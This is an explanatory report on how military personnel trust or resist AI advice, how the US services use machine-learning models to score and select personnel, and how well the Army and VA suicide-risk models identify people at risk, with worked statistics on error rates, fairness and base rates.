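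Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to whether the cadets made the right choice. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the software. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but there was nothing like the mass reversals in the robot experiment.

The two results are compatible. Holbrook's participants had to recall a mark they had seen for less than a second, while the Australians could watch a person walk toward them holding a rifle or a camera. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries, the larger group from which the West Point study drew its civilians. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores.

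It is partly sensible for people to rely on a machine when they doubt their own judgment, but their doubt is a poor guide to how well the machine works. The truck-spotting tool described earlier would perform worst at dusk, when the analyst would most want its help because visibility was poorest.

### How serving personnel respond

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

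*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and the team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for assuming, without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a targeting system's recommendations, though he adds that his own result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

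"Aversion" may not be the right word here. When more civilians are in danger, a commander should want to be surer before attacking, whoever supplies the information. But the participants also treated the same kind of information differently depending on its source. That is a mistake only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers, which approval rates alone cannot show. A soldier who knows that human analysts are held accountable for their work, and who has never seen the software's record, has a reason to prefer the analysts.

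Resistance to AI advice seems strongest when the advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants raised the same moral conflicts with both, but many questioned whether the robot had any standing to advise them. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," wrote one. Some agreed with the robot's suggestion but said they had reached the same view for their own reasons. People are not always good judges of what influenced them, so these accounts may understate the robot's effect. Even so, the participants accepted the machine as a source of information but not of values, a distinction much like the one between prediction and judgment.

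More senior officers appear to think about trust in a similarly mixed way. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services will draw many of their generals and admirals from this group. Lushenko described imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features to each officer and asked how far they would trust each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones.

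Moving from the lowest to the highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31, while moving from the lowest to the highest precision raised it by only 0.11. What these officers called trust therefore included both reliability and how bad the results would be, which the threshold rule counts separately. An officer who combines the two may reject a reliable forecast because the action it supports is terrible, when the right response would be to believe the forecast and refuse the action.

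A few of the written comments went further. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future. No test result could change that refusal to trust AI fully, so it isn't calibrated trust. However, Lushenko surveyed officers about hypothetical systems, and an officer who distrusts AI in a survey may still follow it late at night with a deadline approaching.

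### Habit and reliability

The evidence from military samples suggests reluctance to trust AI more than blind obedience. Automation bias is still a concern, because these experiments were short, the participants knew that researchers were studying their choices, and few of them had any chance to get used to the system. A watch officer who has seen a program be right for six months may trust it more than a cadet who has used it for 12 minutes.

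Good systems encourage people to trust them out of habit. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its users worse at catching its mistakes.

Greater automation bias need not make the overall results worse. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch half of the mistakes, so five get through. A better program is wrong in only two cases in 100, but its users have come to expect it to be right and catch only one mistake in ten, so fewer than two get through. The headquarters makes fewer errors even though its users have become more biased. Commanders should worry most about automation bias when a trusted program meets new conditions. If a new theater or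 an enemy's deception pushes the program's error rate back up to 10 in 100, and the users still catch only one mistake in ten, nine will get through, nearly twice as many as with the original program.

### What seems to help

Governments name training most often as the remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit, but the researchers did not assign some people to training and others to none. Horowitz and Kahn found that a little knowledge might even increase reliance. They scored their 9,000 participants on knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. The chance that a person would change an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know just enough about a subject to think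 they understand it.

The curve is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the researchers take it to be. They made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The curve still gives a training officer reason to be careful with a one-hour introduction that leaves people impressed. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and computer-generated faces, which found that people with a favorable view of AI may be at higher risk of being misled by it. The West Point study found no such link with attitudes. Practice in which people see the system fail, and learn when it has failed, seems more promising than general instruction, given the earlier evidence from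 Berger and colleagues that people and AI did better together when people learned the outcomes.

Telling users how far to rely on a system can change what they do, at least if they have learned to care about such information. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, 8.5 percent of the time against 4.6. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to them. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the tested adviser and the untested one, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables give higher overall rates of changing answers than its text does, so the contrast between the groups is safer to use than the exact levels.)

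Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible, but it did not help them in this experiment, because the researchers had made the "tested" adviser's advice right or wrong at random too. A label can improve decisions only if it is true. The same applies to a percentage beside each recommendation, which none of these experiments tried. If the percentage looks like a calibrated probability but isn't one, it will mislead careful users more than careless ones, because the careful users are the ones who act on it.

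Many people first suggest making users decide before they see the advice. Holbrook's participants and those in both aircraft experiments did this. It was plainly not enough for Holbrook's participants, who still gave way in more than half of the disagreements. The experiments can't show how much it helped, because none included a group that saw the advice first. Deciding first might also encourage aversion to the advice, if people become attached to an answer once they have given it.

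Deciding first also leaves a record. If a headquarters keeps the first answer, the machine's advice, the final answer and, once it is known, the correct answer, it can count how often its staff gave up a right answer for a wrong one and how often they rejected a correction they needed. It can't count either from the final answers alone. It should count only the cases in which the person and the machine disagreed, or it will have the same problem as the West Point figures.

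Explanations have the most mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap in approvals between human and machine advice, and *Black Box Warfare* also reports that recommendations were evaluated more thoughtfully. But more approvals are an improvement only if the commander ought to approve the extra strikes. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can make people more willing to accept bad advice. A 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, helps to reconcile these findings. The designs that best reduced automation bias got users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

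On that evidence, an explanation is useful to the extent that it gives the user something to check. An explanation such as "Vehicle pattern consistent with a mobile launcher" gives an analyst nothing to check. A display that shows the image, when it was taken and the intercepted message behind the identification lets the analyst notice, for example, that the image is three weeks old. The analyst also needs time to look, so a commander who demands an answer in 20 seconds loses most of the benefit of even a good display.

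None of these remedies does much about errors of omission, because an accurate probability, a first opinion and a checkable explanation all concern a case the system has already flagged. To find what the system missed, a headquarters would have to send people to look at places and files it did not flag, even if only a random sample. That takes staff time and will usually turn up nothing, so a busy unit will be tempted to drop it first.

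## Careers: selecting, promoting and assigning service members

Armed forces used scores to choose people long before they had AI, and psychologists have compared such scores with expert judgment for decades. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of questions such as which students would get good grades and which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them, a simple formula predicted at least as well as the experts, who often had more information. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. One reason is that people, unlike formulas, are inconsistent. An officer may mark the same file differently on Monday and on Friday.

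In 1955, Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, changed how the Israeli army interviewed recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression of how well he would do, but the army had found that these impressions were almost useless for predicting performance. As Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he had the interviewers ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality and sociability, and score each trait before going on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving one more score. Some months later, the army asked commanders how the recruits were doing and found that the sum of the six scores had predicted their answers far better than the old impressions, though still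 only moderately well. The final intuitive score did just as well as the sum, and the army decided to count both.

The interviewers' intuition was useful once they had collected the facts trait by trait. A promotion board could use the same method without software by scoring each part of an officer's file before forming a view of the officer.

Consistency is a drawback when a formula is wrong, because the formula makes the same mistake about everyone. *How the U.S. Air Force Can Incorporate New Data Technologies* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) traces the US military entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, to research in the 1960s and 1970s on predicting recruits' success in hundreds of jobs. When the services introduced new versions of the test in 1976, they converted the results with a faulty table that gave low scorers too much credit. By the time they corrected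 it in 1980, more than 300,000 people whose true scores fell below the standard had enlisted. The questions were sound and the clerks used the table properly, so nothing in any one recruit's file looked wrong.

The services could learn how these recruits would perform only because they had enlisted them by mistake. Later research found that the recruits did worse on average than those who met the standard, but that many served satisfactorily.

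### Scoring officers from their evaluations

Much of an officer's record is prose, which older formulas could not use. RAND researchers Schulker, Lim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* that software could score it. They trained models on a large sample of written evaluations, labeled to show which ones indicated the best performance. Schulker told Federal News Network that the goal was to score an officer's record as a human judge would. The models did this accurately and picked up signals in the text that nobody had programmed into them. The hardest practical problem was turning old paper evaluations into usable text.

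The team saw several uses for the scores, including policy analysis, career advice and competitive selection. They were most worried about privacy, fairness and unexplained results where a score would alter someone's career. An analyst who uses 20,000 scores to study a new policy's effects can tolerate many individual errors, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. But in a decision about one officer, an error in that officer's score is not offset by errors in other officers' scores.

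RAND followed this with five volumes in 2024. One of them, RAND's *Machine Learning in Air Force Human Resource Management*, offers a way to vet a proposed use before anyone builds it, by asking what it would be worth, whether it is technically feasible and how complicated it would be to introduce. Another, by Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, sets out the method:

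1. Break each evaluation into individual terms.
2. Record which terms each officer's file contains.
3. Fit a model that predicts past board decisions from those terms.
4. Turn the model's results into something a board can use, such as a score or a summary.

The researchers used this method to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, as well as the scores that boards gave officers competing for places in professional education. Simple models that only checked whether certain terms were present did about as well as deep learning, which is far more complex. With the simple models, anyone can see which phrases raised or lowered a score, and expert raters recognized those phrases as meaningful. The system can also produce a summary of the strongest and most damaging statements in a file. A board member can check this summary against the file in a minute or two, which is harder to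 do with a score alone.

Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, propose testing whether a system is accurate, fair and explainable as a safeguard. RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* describes how RAND tried these tests on models built for promotion and education boards. Schulker and colleagues want the Air Force to publish acceptable limits for each class of use, start with limited cases, and then gradually give the software more influence or use it for weightier decisions. This is sensible, provided the service sets the limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, an office that has already paid for a system will be tempted to declare any result acceptable.

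In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to senior enlisted personnel. The best models combined the written evaluations with ordinary administrative data and were more accurate than the earlier version on stricter measures. Hyde and colleagues recommend putting the system into operation.

### The Army's command list

The US Army used a model called AutoCSL to decide whom to invite to compete for battalion command in fiscal 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023). Officers who accept go through a long assessment with interviews. Before AutoCSL, senior officers traveled to Fort Knox to read candidates' files, and drawing up the invitations took up to eight weeks.

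The Army's developers trained AutoCSL on about 300,000 past evaluations. They used three items from each: a senior rater's short narrative, the box the senior rater ticked to rank the officer, and the box a more junior rater ticked. Senior raters can put at most 49 percent of officers in the top box, so the ticks are informative. The developers chose a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, because they could inspect its workings and it was almost as accurate as more complex models. They ran it on a Thursday night. The Army's branches checked the list on Friday morning, and a general had it by about two that afternoon. Leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions.

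AutoCSL scored 96.4 percent of evaluations within half a point of the score a person had given. But an officer's file contains many evaluations. If it has ten and the larger misses fall at random, the chance that at least one is off by more than half a point is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 31 percent. The other nine would usually outweigh it, but they might not for an officer near the cutoff.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reports that in one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because raters in that branch worded their evaluations differently. Staff had to add more than 30 officers by hand. Retraining has since reduced wrongful exclusions to fewer than five officers a year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

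The improvement is probably real, but that figure includes only the omissions that somebody noticed. Branch leaders restore officers they know and think well of, so an able officer without such a supporter could be left off the invitation list and never counted as an error. The Army could look for these officers by inviting a random sample of those below the cutoff, perhaps 50 a year, to the same assessment as everyone else. Leaders would have good reason to trust the screen if hardly any of them did well, but if ten did, leaders would know that it was excluding able officers.

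### What a past board can teach a model

A model that predicts board decisions relies on a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the Army wants to know, which is who would command a battalion well. The Army's records show how reviewers scored evaluations, so a model that reproduced those scores perfectly would reflect what the reviewers liked, which may not be what makes a good commander.

Meehl's findings therefore give these systems less support than they might seem to. In the studies he reviewed, researchers could check both the formula and the expert against something that happened later, such as a parole violation. A formula that imitates experts hasn't been shown to be more accurate than they are. If boards judge correctly in 70 of 100 cases whether an officer would lead well, and a model agrees with the boards in 90 of 100, the model may be right in only 66. Assuming its disagreements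 are unrelated to whether the board was right, it would be right in 63 cases where it agreed with a correct board and in 3 where it disagreed with a mistaken one. Its supplier could still truthfully claim that it predicts board decisions with 90 percent accuracy.

But a model that imitates human judges can sometimes be more accurate than they are. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to the judgments of 29 clinicians, and the formulas generally diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did. A formula applies a judge's usual policy without the judge's occasional lapses. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the Army team behind AutoCSL, told DefenseScoop that when her team looked into cases where the model and a reviewer disagreed sharply, they found some in which the reviewer had missed something or had been unusually harsh.

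A model can correct for one harsh reader because most of the readers in its training data were not harsh, but it can't correct for a preference that most of them shared. If boards spent 20 years favoring officers who had worked as aides to generals, the model would favor them too, and it would look accurate in any test against those boards' decisions. Hyde and colleagues describe their system as an objective benchmark for comparing raters' decisions. It applies a consistent standard, but that standard comes mostly from other raters' earlier decisions.

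More data of the same kind will not solve this. An officer whom a board picks for a prestigious school gets better jobs afterwards, then stronger evaluations, then another promotion. A model that predicts that promotion is partly measuring the effect of the board's earlier choice. Models of suicide risk at least predict an event that is separate from anyone's opinion of the soldier's file.

Better measures of performance exist, although none is perfect. For assignments, *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting data on officers' satisfaction with their jobs and their supervisors' satisfaction with them. Swedish data allowed a stronger test. Psychologists interviewed young men at conscription and scored their fitness for service, including their ability to cope with stress. In a 2011 study,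 the economists Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman compared those scores with the men's later earnings and employment. Men who later had very low earnings or were unemployed tended to have scored badly in the interview, more so than in the written tests of ability. Earnings do not measure leadership, but the army psychologists did not influence them, so they could not have made their own predictions come true.

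### Fairness and base rates

Even a model with a good measure of performance could treat groups of people differently. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, drew three principles from the department's policies at the time, and matched each one with a mathematical test:

- Careers should be free of discrimination, so the model should not use race, religion or sex.
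- Careers should depend on merit, so deserving officers should have the same chance of selection whatever group they belong to.
- The forces should resemble the country, so the model should select the same share of each group.

Leaving a characteristic out of a model may do little to prevent bias. The AutoCSL team said in 2023 that it kept branch, race and sex out of the training and used them only to check the results for bias. The algorithm still left out military intelligence officers because of the wording of evaluations. If raters describe women and men in different words, a model could similarly treat them differently, even without data on their sex.

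The other two principles can conflict with each other, and merit has more than one meaning. In an example with two groups of 100 officers, 50 in group A and 20 in group B would do well in the higher grade. A model recommends 80 percent of the suited officers and 20 percent of the unsuited ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both. The last column shows the results if the service sets a stricter threshold for group B so that a recommendation is equally reliable in both groups.

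| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited officers | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Suited and recommended | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Unsuited but recommended | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of suited officers recommended | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Share of unsuited officers recommended | 20% | 20% | 4% |

With equal error rates, a recommendation is right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent in group B. A board that learned this would start to discount recommendations for officers from group B, including those for the 16 who deserved them. With the stricter threshold, recommendations are equally likely to be right in both groups, but a suited officer in group B has a 60 percent chance of getting one instead of 80. To select equal shares, the model would have to recommend 50 officers from group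 B, as it does from group A, and at least 30 of them would be unsuited.

The conflict follows from the formula for positive predictive value. Even when error rates are equal across two groups, the share of recommendations that are right depends on each group's base rate, which here is the share of its officers who are suited. If a model never recommended an unsuited officer, all its recommendations would be right in both groups. But if it missed some suited officers, an officer it didn't recommend would still be more likely to be suited in the group with the higher base rate. When base rates differ, only a model that made no mistakes could meet both standards.

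Someone therefore has to choose between them, and the choice is not technical. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), observe that models can force organizations to rank values they would prefer not to rank. They also warn that statistical corrections between groups may be lawful in personnel decisions only in limited circumstances. The Pentagon dropped one of the three goals in January 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred goals and quotas based on sex, race or ethnicity. The conflict in the table remains, because both of its standards reward merit.

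A harder problem is that every figure in the table depends on someone knowing who is suited. Saling told DefenseScoop that the files of women and minority officers scored lower on average than those of white men. She added that many of the white men were in armor, infantry and prestigious command jobs, and that the Army did not yet know how much of the gap came from unequal opportunities. If raters undervalue some officers, fewer of them will look suited, and a model tested against those ratings could show equal error rates while repeating the raters' mistake. Zhang et al. (2023), in *Personnel Psychology*, conclude that machine learning is unlikely to resolve differences in selection rates between groups but may bring incremental improvements.

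### Auditing a model and auditing a board

Cabreros and colleagues argue that people are biased too and that a well-built algorithm is easier to audit and alter, so these difficulties are not a reason to leave selection to people alone. An auditor can change one phrase in each of 10,000 old files, rerun the model overnight and see which scores change. If the results are unfair by some chosen standard, the developers can use RAND's software tool to constrain the model to meet it and measure how much accuracy they lose. Nobody can test a board this way, because its members disperse, its deliberations are confidential, and a second reading of the same files would not exactly repeat the first.

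RAND's researchers concede that people can audit human decisions as well. A service can compare the promotion rates of similar officers from different groups, whether a board or a model chose them. But it can't rerun a board with one fact changed, as it can a model. The model has this advantage only if it is audited by someone who has access to it and the authority to stop its use.

Gelder and colleagues emphasize the risks more. A model trained on decisions that contained errors or prejudice may perpetuate them, and it may perform poorly on people unlike those in its data. Its complexity can hide these problems. The precision and scale of such models can also increase the damage. A faulty model affects every file it scores until someone corrects it, whereas a prejudiced member of a promotion board affects only the files before that board, and the other members can outvote him.

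The missing military intelligence officers partly support both sides. A single fault in the algorithm hurt a whole branch at once, which is the harm from scale that worries Gelder and colleagues. But the fault was easy to see because it affected the whole branch. If tired readers had overlooked 30 good officers scattered across every branch, probably no one would have found out, and no one could have retrained the readers by the following year.

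Appeals are harder to protect. Mickey Addison, a retired Air Force colonel, argues in MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards* that passed-over candidates will have grounds for a complaint if software summarizes, ranks or flags records before a board sees them, and the service neither discloses this nor has clear authority for it. He has a good argument in the case of officers, because the U.S. Code's *Reports of selection boards* requires members of an officer promotion board to certify that they carefully considered the record of every officer whose name the board received. They could not honestly certify this if software had removed some of the records. Pentagon policy has let boards consider automated summaries of information in officers' records since 2013, according to Gelder and colleagues, but a board that receives a summary still has the record itself.

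The officer also has to know that a score existed. Special selection boards reconsider officers after certain errors, but they are of little use to someone who can't discover the error. A service could fix much of this by sending officers their scores before the board meets, along with the phrases that raised or lowered them most. This would be straightforward with RAND's simple models.

Letting officers see how they are scored makes the system easier to game. Addison already advises airmen to write performance statements in standard terms that software can easily parse. Hyde and colleagues want to show personnel what contributes most to career outcomes, perhaps through automated feedback. If raters learned that a certain phrase added half a point, they would all use it, and it would no longer distinguish good officers from average ones. Raters have always used coded language for promotion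 boards, but a board member may notice that a phrase has become a cliché before the model is next retrained. On balance, the officer's right to see the score matters more than the risk of gaming, because the service can retrain the model when phrases lose their value, while an officer may never recover from an error that stayed secret.

Once a model replaces human reviewers at the screening stage, they stop producing the scores needed to train the next version. The Army would have to keep people scoring a sample of evaluations by hand, without seeing the model's scores, or later versions could be trained on scores from earlier ones.

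### What the services use now

By 2026 the US services were using software in personnel work for tasks that called for very different amounts of trust.

| System | What it does | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Army personnel agents | Answer routine questions and summarize case histories | Someone gets bad information, and may be able to ask again |
| Navy Project Compass | Emails sailors suggestions for their next job | The sailor can ignore it and apply elsewhere |
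| Full Power Navy | Picks out sailors who may be about to leave | A commander has a needless talk, or misses a useful one |
| Army enlisted boards (pilot) | Screens out files that seem uncompetitive | The board may not read a good soldier's file |
| Army command invitations | Scores evaluations and ranks officers | An officer cannot compete unless a leader steps in |

The agents at the Army's Human Resources Command are the newest of these. Salesforce's *U.S. Army HRC Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support* (2026), the supplier's August announcement, describes software that handles routine inquiries around the clock, summarizes case histories and finds relevant policy. The command was the first organization in the department to adopt it, but Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Deployment*, an analysis by a consultancy, indicates that the agents had not yet been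 fully deployed. Dietz (2026), in *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting*, reports that the Army's recruiters also have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions about policy and regulations.

Project Compass advises sailors and leaves the assignment to a detailer, the official who matches people to posts. According to MyNavy HR, the Navy's personnel site, each sailor gets between about 3 and 14 suggestions, depending on the level of confidence in the matches, and may apply for any other job. Compass does not consider some family circumstances, such as a spouse who is also in the military, so the detailer has to. Since sailors and detailers lose little by rejecting a suggestion, the software is worth using even if it is only somewhat better than browsing a list.

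Full Power Navy looks for sailors in high-demand jobs whose data suggest they are close to leaving, so that their commanders can talk to them and offer alternatives. *AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 3,300 sailors who had begun to leave changed their minds in a little over a year, and that 20 percent more of the target group were choosing to stay. In *Navy Deploys AI Tool to Match Sailors with Jobs* (MeriTalk), a Navy official credits the job-matching tool with a 40 percent rise in second-term retention.

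Both claims give the software too much credit. Some of the 3,300 would have changed their minds anyway, and others stayed because a commander offered them a post near home. The matching tool had been running for less than a year when the official spoke. The Navy would need to compare sailors each program reached with similar sailors it did not reach to learn what the program adds. The stakes are still low enough to justify trying both programs, as long as the prediction that a sailor will leave is kept out of evaluations. A commander who reads "likely to leave" as a sign of disloyalty could rate the sailor lower in the next evaluation and damage the career of someone the score was meant to help.

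The Army's pilot for enlisted promotions combines two tasks that deserve separate treatment. Officials told Task & Purpose that the software checks whether soldiers meet requirements such as schooling and job history. This is a factual check, so a leader can rely on it heavily if the records are complete, and a soldier can prove it wrong with a certificate. The Army has also built an algorithm that scores evaluation reports, but that score is a prediction of what a reviewer would think, so a soldier can't disprove it with a document. The Army wants to apply the pilot's lessons to officer boards, but officials say they first need further authority from Congress.

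In May 2026 the Air Force was still experimenting with AI for its promotion boards. Its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said that the service was "not letting AI pick" but automating background work so that people could see the records more clearly, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). He also said that the service was looking at how it ran past boards as part of the experiments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. The experiments may well inherit the proxy problem as a result.

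Background work can also influence a decision more than its name suggests. When a clerk uses a summary of an officer's case history to answer a question about back pay, the summary is administrative help. But if a board reads the same summary instead of the 60-page file, and the summary omits the reason for a gap in the officer's service, the board may pass the officer over even though no one assigned a score.

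## Predicting which service members are at risk of suicide

The proxy problem is smaller for suicide than for promotion, but suicide is much rarer. Nassif, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFEGUARD* that 523 US service members died by suicide in 2023. The Army's suicide rate averaged 18.5 deaths per 100,000 soldiers a year from 2004 to 2009. At that rate, a battalion of 800 would lose one soldier to suicide about every seven years, which is too rarely for any commander to learn from experience which soldiers are in danger.

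Asking soldiers directly about suicidal thoughts misses most of those who later attempt suicide. Nassif and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 95 percent of suicide attempts were by soldiers who had not reported suicidal thoughts at a health assessment in the previous six months. Some probably hid their thoughts for fear of the consequences, and others may have had none on the day. Veterans' answers are only somewhat more informative. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, by McCarthy, reports that 72 percent of suicides among Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) patients were by those who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts.

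### From records to a ranking

Researchers therefore turned to existing records. The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS) drew on more than 50 Army and Defense Department databases. Its researchers built separate models for high-risk periods in a career, such as the first year of service, the months after a stay in a psychiatric hospital and the move to civilian life. Each model identifies combinations of factors in health and service records that preceded suicidal behavior, then ranks soldiers by predicted risk.

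The VA's program, REACH VET, uses one model for all its patients. Its developers took the records of every VA patient who died by suicide between 2009 and 2011, along with a 1 percent sample of those who survived each month. They fitted a formula with 381 variables to half of the data and tested it on the rest. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who also worked on Army STARRS, then helped cut the variables to 61, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain prescriptions and diagnoses such as depression. Since 2017 the VA has run the model every month and flagged the top 0.1 percent of patients at each facility. Because each facility flags a fixed share of its patients, a patient flagged at one hospital may not be flagged at another, even with the same predicted risk.

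A coordinator at the facility sees the flagged patient's name on a dashboard and alerts a clinician. The clinician reviews the patient's care, gets in touch and may offer more appointments or help with a safety plan, which lists ways to cope and people to call in a crisis. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that the call has no script but might begin, "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". According to McCarthy's figures, clinicians tried to reach 43 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99 percent in September 2021.

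### How many flagged people die

The best-known Army model predicts suicide among soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals. In *Predicting suicides after psychiatric hospitalization in US Army soldiers* (2015), Kessler, Warner and colleagues studied 53,769 hospitalizations from 2004 to 2009. Within 12 months of discharge, 68 soldiers died by suicide. The 5 percent of hospitalizations that the model ranked as riskiest preceded 52.9 percent of those deaths, according to *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, a review of the project.

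That is an impressive concentration of risk, but it amounts to about 36 deaths after some 2,690 hospitalizations, or 1.3 percent. The review also gives a rate of 3,824 deaths per 100,000 person-years, which is easy to misread as meaning that 3.8 percent of the flagged soldiers died. The two figures differ because researchers observed the riskiest soldiers for an average of only about four months per hospitalization, presumably because many left the Army or went back into the hospital, so the 1.3 percent may leave out some later deaths.

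The VA's model, REACH VET, searches a much larger population for a much rarer event. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated its scores for five months of 2018. Each month, it flagged an average of 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients, and an average of 3.4 of those flagged died by suicide within 30 days. The table compares this result with those from the Army, from a longer follow-up of REACH VET patients, and from a VA model for patients leaving psychiatric hospitals.

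| Flagged group | Time after flag | Died by suicide | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, average month in 2018 | 30 days | 3.4 of 6,276 (0.05%) | 99.95% |
| REACH VET, newly flagged 2017–18 | 6 months | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 99.7% |
| VA psychiatric discharges, top 5% | 12 months | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Army psychiatric discharges, top 5% | Up to 12 months | 36 of about 2,690 (1.3%) | 98.7% |

In the first row, the model flagged about 1,850 people for each one who died within the month. This is mostly because suicide is rare. All VA patients together had about 179 suicides a month, so even a perfect model that had to flag 6,276 patients would be wrong about 97 percent of them. Flagged patients were still 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. A clinician can therefore take a flag to mean that a patient is in far more danger than usual but is still unlikely to die within the month.

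The hit rate was just as low when nobody phoned the flagged patients, which suggests that it isn't low because the calls kept patients alive. In the study in the second row, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before anyone acted on its scores. Of the 36,602 patients it would have flagged, 92 (0.25 percent) died by suicide within six months.

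Missed patients are a bigger danger than needless flags. Harris and colleagues found that 98.1 percent of suicides were among patients the model had not flagged. They call these patients "lower-risk" rather than "low-risk" because some are in great danger but fall just outside the top 0.1 percent. A doctor who took the lack of a flag as reassurance would make the error of omission described earlier, and the patient might die.

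Models do better when they start with people already known to be at risk. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes the VA's model for psychiatric discharges, which would have reached 22 to 32 percent of the patients who later died by suicide if it had flagged 5 percent of all patients discharged. That is well short of the Army's 53 percent, but the Army figure rests on only 68 deaths and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Nassif and colleagues, including Kessler, say that this approach found nearly three times as many of the veterans who later died by suicide as REACH VET did, for the same number of people flagged.

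### Whether the calls help

An accurate ranking is useful only if acting on it helps patients. Measuring that benefit is difficult because people are flagged when they are at their worst, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues used data on 173,313 people to measure how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after. They compared this with the change among patients from before the program existed whom the model would have flagged. They then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients ranked just below the cutoff, to remove the effect of other changes at the VA.

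Flagged patients kept about 0.3 more appointments each over six months and had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients. Among patients without a recent safety plan, the chance of getting one rose by about 8 percentage points. The chance of a recorded suicide attempt fell by 2 points before adjustment for age and sex, and by 5 points after. The size of the benefit is uncertain because such a simple adjustment changed it so much. Its direction is more believable, because clinicians who watch patients closely should record more attempts, not fewer.

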